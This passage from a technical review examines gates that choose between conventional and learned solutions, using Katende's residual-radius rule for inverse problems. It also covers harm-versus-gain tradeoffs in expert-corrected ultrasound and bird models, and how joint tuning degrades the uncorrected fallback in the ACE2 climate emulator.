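Some gates use physical equations instead of labels. In an inverse problem, researchers infer a hidden cause from its effects, such as the position of a heat source from a few temperature readings. Katende (2026), in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty*, describes a rule for choosing between a conventional solution and a learned one. Each solution gets a radius, R, which is meant to be an upper limit on its error:

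R = C × (misfit to the data + violation of the equations + violation of the boundary conditions + noise limit)^p

The gate accepts the learned solution if its radius is no larger than the conventional solution's radius plus an optional tolerance. Otherwise, it returns the conventional solution.

The radius is valid only under three assumptions. First, solutions that nearly fit the data and the equations must also be close to the truth, and C and p must be known. For many inverse problems, this closeness holds only within a restricted class of solutions, so the solution being checked must belong to that class. Second, the measurement noise must have a known upper limit. Third, the true state must satisfy the equations used in the check. This third assumption can fail, as it did in the airflow study by Jabbary and Ghanavati, where the true flow left a nonzero residual on their grid.

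Even when all three hold, "no harm" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere in this field. The theorem guarantees only that the chosen solution's error is no larger than the conventional solution's radius, plus any tolerance. Suppose the conventional solution has a radius of 5 and an actual error of 1, while the learned one has a radius of 4 and an actual error of 3. The gate accepts the learned solution and the guarantee holds, even though the learned solution's error is three times as large as the conventional one's.

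With zero tolerance, C, p and the noise limit have no effect on the choice, because they are the same for both solutions. The gate simply picks the one with the smaller total misfit. Katende tested a version with weighted misfits and an added term for unfinished training in 21,000 simulated trials:

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Accepted, and better than the conventional solution | 1,221 |
| Accepted, but worse | 14 |
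| Rejected, although better | 11,499 |
| Rejected, and not better | 8,266 |

Only 1.1% of the accepted solutions did harm, but the gate rejected about 90% of the solutions that would have helped. Katende made the "learned" solutions by adding random errors to the true answer, so a trained network could give quite different rates.

### When lower harm means less help

All of these methods can reduce harm by correcting less. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in models that diagnose breast ultrasound images. The models first predict descriptions a radiologist would recognise, such as the shape of a lump's margin, and then use them to predict cancer. An expert can replace a wrong description with the right one. These corrections come from people, not a learned corrector, but researchers can measure their harm and gain in the same way.

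The researchers compared models trained to have a low average loss after correction with models trained to have a low worst-case loss. To isolate the response to corrections, they gave both the same starting predictions. They then used the identity

corrected loss = base loss + harm − useful gain

where harm is the average increase in loss, counting improvements as zero, and useful gain is the average decrease, counting harmed cases as zero. Worst-case training lowered the harm in all 21 comparisons, but it lowered the useful gain by more each time, so the corrected loss went up.

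The loss tended to rise more on unfamiliar data. On images from one private collection, the log loss rose by 0.009 for models trained on that collection alone and by 0.179 for models trained only on two public collections. A developer who chose between the two kinds of training by harm alone would have picked the less helpful one on all three image collections.

Halving the correction in the earlier site example involves a similar tradeoff, reducing harm by 1.06 but useful gain by 2.06. If a corrector already has the best possible average performance, any change that reduces harm must reduce useful gain by at least as much, because otherwise the average would improve. An operator who considers a unit of harm at least twice as bad as the loss of a unit of gain would still prefer half the correction.

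Lai and colleagues also tested a training penalty on harm in models that identify bird species. When the starting predictions were held fixed, rescaling the corrections reproduced the penalty's average harm, gain and loss almost exactly for corrections of a single description. An elaborate method may therefore achieve no more than shrinking the corrections would, so developers should compare it with a shrunken correction that does the same amount of harm.

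When the researchers trained the whole model with the penalty, harm fell but log loss rose for all 80 sets of descriptions. Almost all of the rise in log loss was already present before any correction, so corrections looked less harmful partly because the uncorrected predictions had become worse.

### When the fallback is no longer the original model

Gates need a good fallback. For a robot, the best fallback may be a simple action, such as the scripted retreat that worked as well as the learned takeover. More often, the fallback is the base model's output, which developers can make worse by tuning the base model and its corrector together.

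Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, measured this effect in ACE2, a neural network that simulates the atmosphere. After each step, fixed physical rules adjust the network's output to conserve air and water and to remove negative rainfall. The rules are not learned, but the network can come to rely on them. The researchers tuned some copies of ACE2 with the rules on and others with them off, then ran all the copies without the rules.

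| Forecast length | Rainfall RMSE of copies tuned with the rules, relative to copies tuned without |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 60% higher |
| 72 hours | 7% higher |
| 10 days | 13% lower |
| 30 days | 16% lower |

An operator who switched off the corrector after joint tuning would get a much worse one-day rainfall forecast than from a network tuned without it. In longer forecasts, the jointly tuned network predicted rainfall better even with the corrector off, contrary to the researchers' prediction that the gap would grow with time. At 10 days, only rainfall was better, and errors in temperature and in the height of a mid-level pressure surface were 12% and 9% higher. These results come from only three random seeds.

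In a separate experiment with nine seeds, Zhang and colleagues added a small training penalty for errors in the rainfall output before the rules adjust it. Without the penalty, the uncorrected error at 72 hours was 4.9% higher than that of the copies tuned without the rules, but with the penalty it was 4.4% lower. The corrected 24-hour forecast also improved slightly. Developers who tune a base model and its corrector together can therefore protect the fallback by training the uncorrected output too.

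They should also keep a frozen copy of the original model and measure harm against it. Suppose the original has an error of 10, and after joint tuning the error is 16 without the corrector and 11 with it. The corrector appears to reduce error by 5 when compared with the tuned model alone, but the new system's error is still 1 higher than the original model's.
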